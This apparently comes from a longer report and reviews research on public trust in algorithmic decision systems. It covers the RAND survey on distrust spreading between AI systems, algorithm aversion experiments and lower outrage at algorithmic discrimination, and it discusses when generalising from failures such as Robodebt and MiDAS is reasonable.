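In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) presented 5,000 Americans with two cases in a survey for the research organisation RAND. In the first, a well-qualified applicant did not get a job. In the second, a state agency refused an eligible person's unemployment claim as potentially fraudulent. The researchers randomly varied whether AI or people had decided each case. The table shows how many participants considered the decision process in the second case unfair.

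| Second case decided by | After a first case decided by people | After a first case decided by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 65.4% | 74.4% |
| People | 40.5% | 42.8% |

Reading about AI in the first case made people 9 points more likely to call the second AI process unfair. The equivalent change for human decisions was about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Distrust therefore seems to have spread from an employer's hiring software to a government fraud detection system, which are less alike than two states' benefits algorithms. This happened even though the first case was not clearly a failure, since employers often turn down good candidates for legitimate reasons.

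However, participants judged both cases in the same survey, so those who called one AI process unfair may have judged the other the same way to be consistent.

Even among people whose first case involved no AI, 65.4% thought the AI's handling of the second case was unfair, compared with 40.5% when human officials handled it. This 25-point gap is much larger than the 9 points that the earlier AI case added. Most of the harsher judgement of AI in this survey therefore did not depend on having just read about another AI decision, although participants may have remembered real failures.

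Treyger and colleagues conclude that concerns about accuracy and transparency probably mattered more than concerns about bias. In the second case, 72% said the AI process might make too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56% for the human process. Perceived bias did not differ consistently between the two. Non-Hispanic White respondents generally judged algorithms more harshly, relative to human decision-makers, than minority respondents did, which is further evidence against the idea that distrust is greatest among those most exposed to discrimination.

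### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reduce reliance on an algorithm more than on a person after both make the same mistake. It applies to the algorithm that failed rather than to other algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of navigation. If you choose a slower route yourself, you shrug it off, but if your satnav chooses it, you may stop using the satnav.

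They tested the idea in five studies with samples of 206 to 1,036 people. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, while a statistical model made predictions from the same application data. The study had four steps:

1. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see 15 rounds of results from the model, from themselves, from both, or from neither.
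2. Participants chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students.
3. They made the ten predictions.
4. They earned $1 for each chosen prediction within five percentiles of the student's true rank.

The model was more accurate than people in every study. But participants who had seen its results were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. This cost them money. In one study, participants chose between the model and another person, and the pattern was the same, so pride in their own predictions can't be the whole explanation.

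Some participants saw no results, so this experiment has a proper baseline. But it tested the effect of seeing a whole track record, with good and bad predictions, rather than hearing about one terrible failure. Participants also had to make an all-or-nothing choice, unlike a caseworker who can accept one score and reject the next.

Later research found limits to the effect. According to *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people favoured human advice in most studies but machine advice in some. Longoni and colleagues cite work in which people relied more on algorithms for numerical estimates, or when they worried about unfair treatment. They also cite a finding that, if an algorithm could learn, errors reduced reliance on it no more than they reduced reliance on a person.

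People will also use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its predictions, even slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020). *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that adjusting a prediction makes people feel they can correct the algorithm's errors. That could make a tool more acceptable to caseworkers, but benefit claimants normally can't adjust its predictions.

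People can reject good advice without distrusting it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), samples of the American public and the military academy at West Point rejected correct algorithmic advice at almost the same rate, 45.1% and 44.4%. The study calls this algorithm aversion but acknowledges that some participants may only have been confident in their first answer.

Professionals may also have their reputation in mind. An employee who always agrees with the software gives the boss no evidence of skill. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a worker can therefore gain by overruling a more accurate algorithm, even though nobody in the model dislikes or distrusts algorithms. Skilled workers in the model have good reason to disagree with the algorithm more often, so less skilled workers can look skilled by disagreeing too.

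### Less outrage at biased algorithms

People may expect more errors from algorithms but be less angry about their bias. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. In the first, 240 people read a story, based on Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, in which either an algorithm or a human recruiter had marked down women's CVs.

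Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this to perceived motive, since people think a human recruiter may dislike women but doubt that an algorithm can. People were more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had built the algorithm. Companies also received less praise when an algorithm, rather than a person, reduced inequality.

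University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes research in which people objected less to paying a different price based on their age or sex if an algorithm had set it. Marketing professor Alix Barasch explained that people see the algorithm's pricing as "just math, not personal".

The evidence on discrimination is mixed. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results don't come from rival teams. The earlier result is somewhat stronger because it comes from a full paper with more varied samples, while the later one is from a conference poster, but the disagreement is unresolved.

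The RAND survey also complicates the finding on legal liability. Its participants were slightly more willing to take legal action against an unfair decision by AI than one by people. But they were imagining themselves as the victim, whereas Bigman and colleagues asked people to judge a company as outsiders.

Weaker outrage and greater transference can occur together, because outrage depends on blame for what happened and transference on what people expect next. A prejudiced recruiter may deserve more blame than a program, but readers may see the recruiter's prejudice as personal and expect all similar programs to share the program's fault. If both effects hold outside the laboratory, the company that caused the harm could escape some of the anger while organisations with unrelated software lose trust.

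### Voicing distrust and following the advice

In the laboratory experiments on biased advice, many people followed an AI they knew made mistakes. Several explanations could reconcile this with the distrust people express in surveys and in the experiments above.

Whether people rely on a system depends on the alternative. Suppose a caseworker believes that a system is right in 70% of difficult cases and that her own judgement is right in 60%. She can sensibly follow its advice and still tell a pollster that she doesn't trust it, because a 30% error rate is far too high for decisions about fraud.

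People who rarely see an algorithm's mistakes also have less reason to abandon it, even if they have read about failures elsewhere. Participants in the study of business students saw the true answer after each of the 15 predictions, so the model's errors were hard to miss. But a bail judge never learns whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released.

Checking advice also takes effort, so a tired doctor who doubts AI in general may still accept a plausible diagnosis. Many people have no way of acting on their distrust. Longoni and colleagues point out that claimants can't choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their case, only whether to apply.

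### Little evidence from real scandals

Researchers do not seem to have tracked the same people's trust in decision systems before and after the Dutch, Australian or English scandals. Most available surveys began too late or asked about AI or government in general.

Even good trend data would be hard to interpret, because other things could also have affected trust at the time of these scandals. England's grading dispute happened during the pandemic, which affected trust in government for many other reasons. The Robodebt commission reported in 2023, just as ChatGPT was changing opinions of AI. The Dutch scandal also involved harsh laws and officials who gave wrong or incomplete information, so a fall in trust would not show how much people blamed the software.

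Changes in behaviour can also be misleading evidence of distrust. The fall in Detroit's facial recognition searches, for example, may reflect the city's legal settlement rather than officers' distrust.

Benefit applications would provide a better test. If failures discourage people from applying, claims among eligible people should have fallen in Michigan relative to similar states after news of the false fraud accusations, with the largest drop among people who had heard the news. Researchers would need to account for changes in unemployment and benefit rules. They also could not assume the software was the reason for a drop, because people have good reason to avoid an agency that falsely accuses claimants of fraud, whether software or staff make the accusations.

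Researchers could also use a survey that happens to be under way when a major AI failure becomes public, comparing people interviewed just before the news with those interviewed just after. This would show only a short-term effect, but it would involve real news and people who had not signed up to read about algorithms.

### When one failure is a good guide to another

Longoni and colleagues call transference overgeneralising because agencies buy systems from different suppliers or build their own. But their experiments measured only whether participants generalised more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. They did not compare participants' expectations with the real chance that another system would fail.

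That chance can be high. According to Treyger and colleagues, 27 American states were using the same facial recognition supplier, ID.me, to combat unemployment fraud in July 2021. A claimant in New York who read about an error by this software in Colorado would have had good reason to worry. Similarly, the fault in the biased health-care algorithm extended beyond the hospital where researchers found it.

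Separate systems can also share a bad method, as Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS did with income averaging. Either failure was a good reason to question other agencies that used income averaging, but it was very little evidence about a model that reads X-rays.

Uncertainty about who supplied a system affects the estimated risk that it is faulty. Suppose, for example, that 20% of unrelated benefit systems have a serious fault, but a system from the same supplier as a failed one has a 90% chance of sharing its fault.

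| What a claimant knows about the supplier | Chance that their state's system is faulty |
|---|---|
| Different from the failed system's | 20% |
| Same as the failed system's | 90% |
| Unknown, with a 50% chance that it is the same | 55% (half of 90% plus half of 20%) |

A claimant who knows nothing about the supplier is right to be more worried after the failure, even if their state's system later turns out to be unrelated and sound. Two human officials in different states are less likely to share a fault, unless they had the same training or follow the same rules. People may therefore be partly right to generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a human official's.

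Longoni and colleagues suggest that governments can limit the spread of distrust by explaining that their systems differ. An agency should say this only if it is true, because it would otherwise falsely reassure people whose state had bought the faulty software. Publishing each system's supplier, method and measured error rate would be more useful, because people who read about a failure elsewhere could then check whether it could happen to them.
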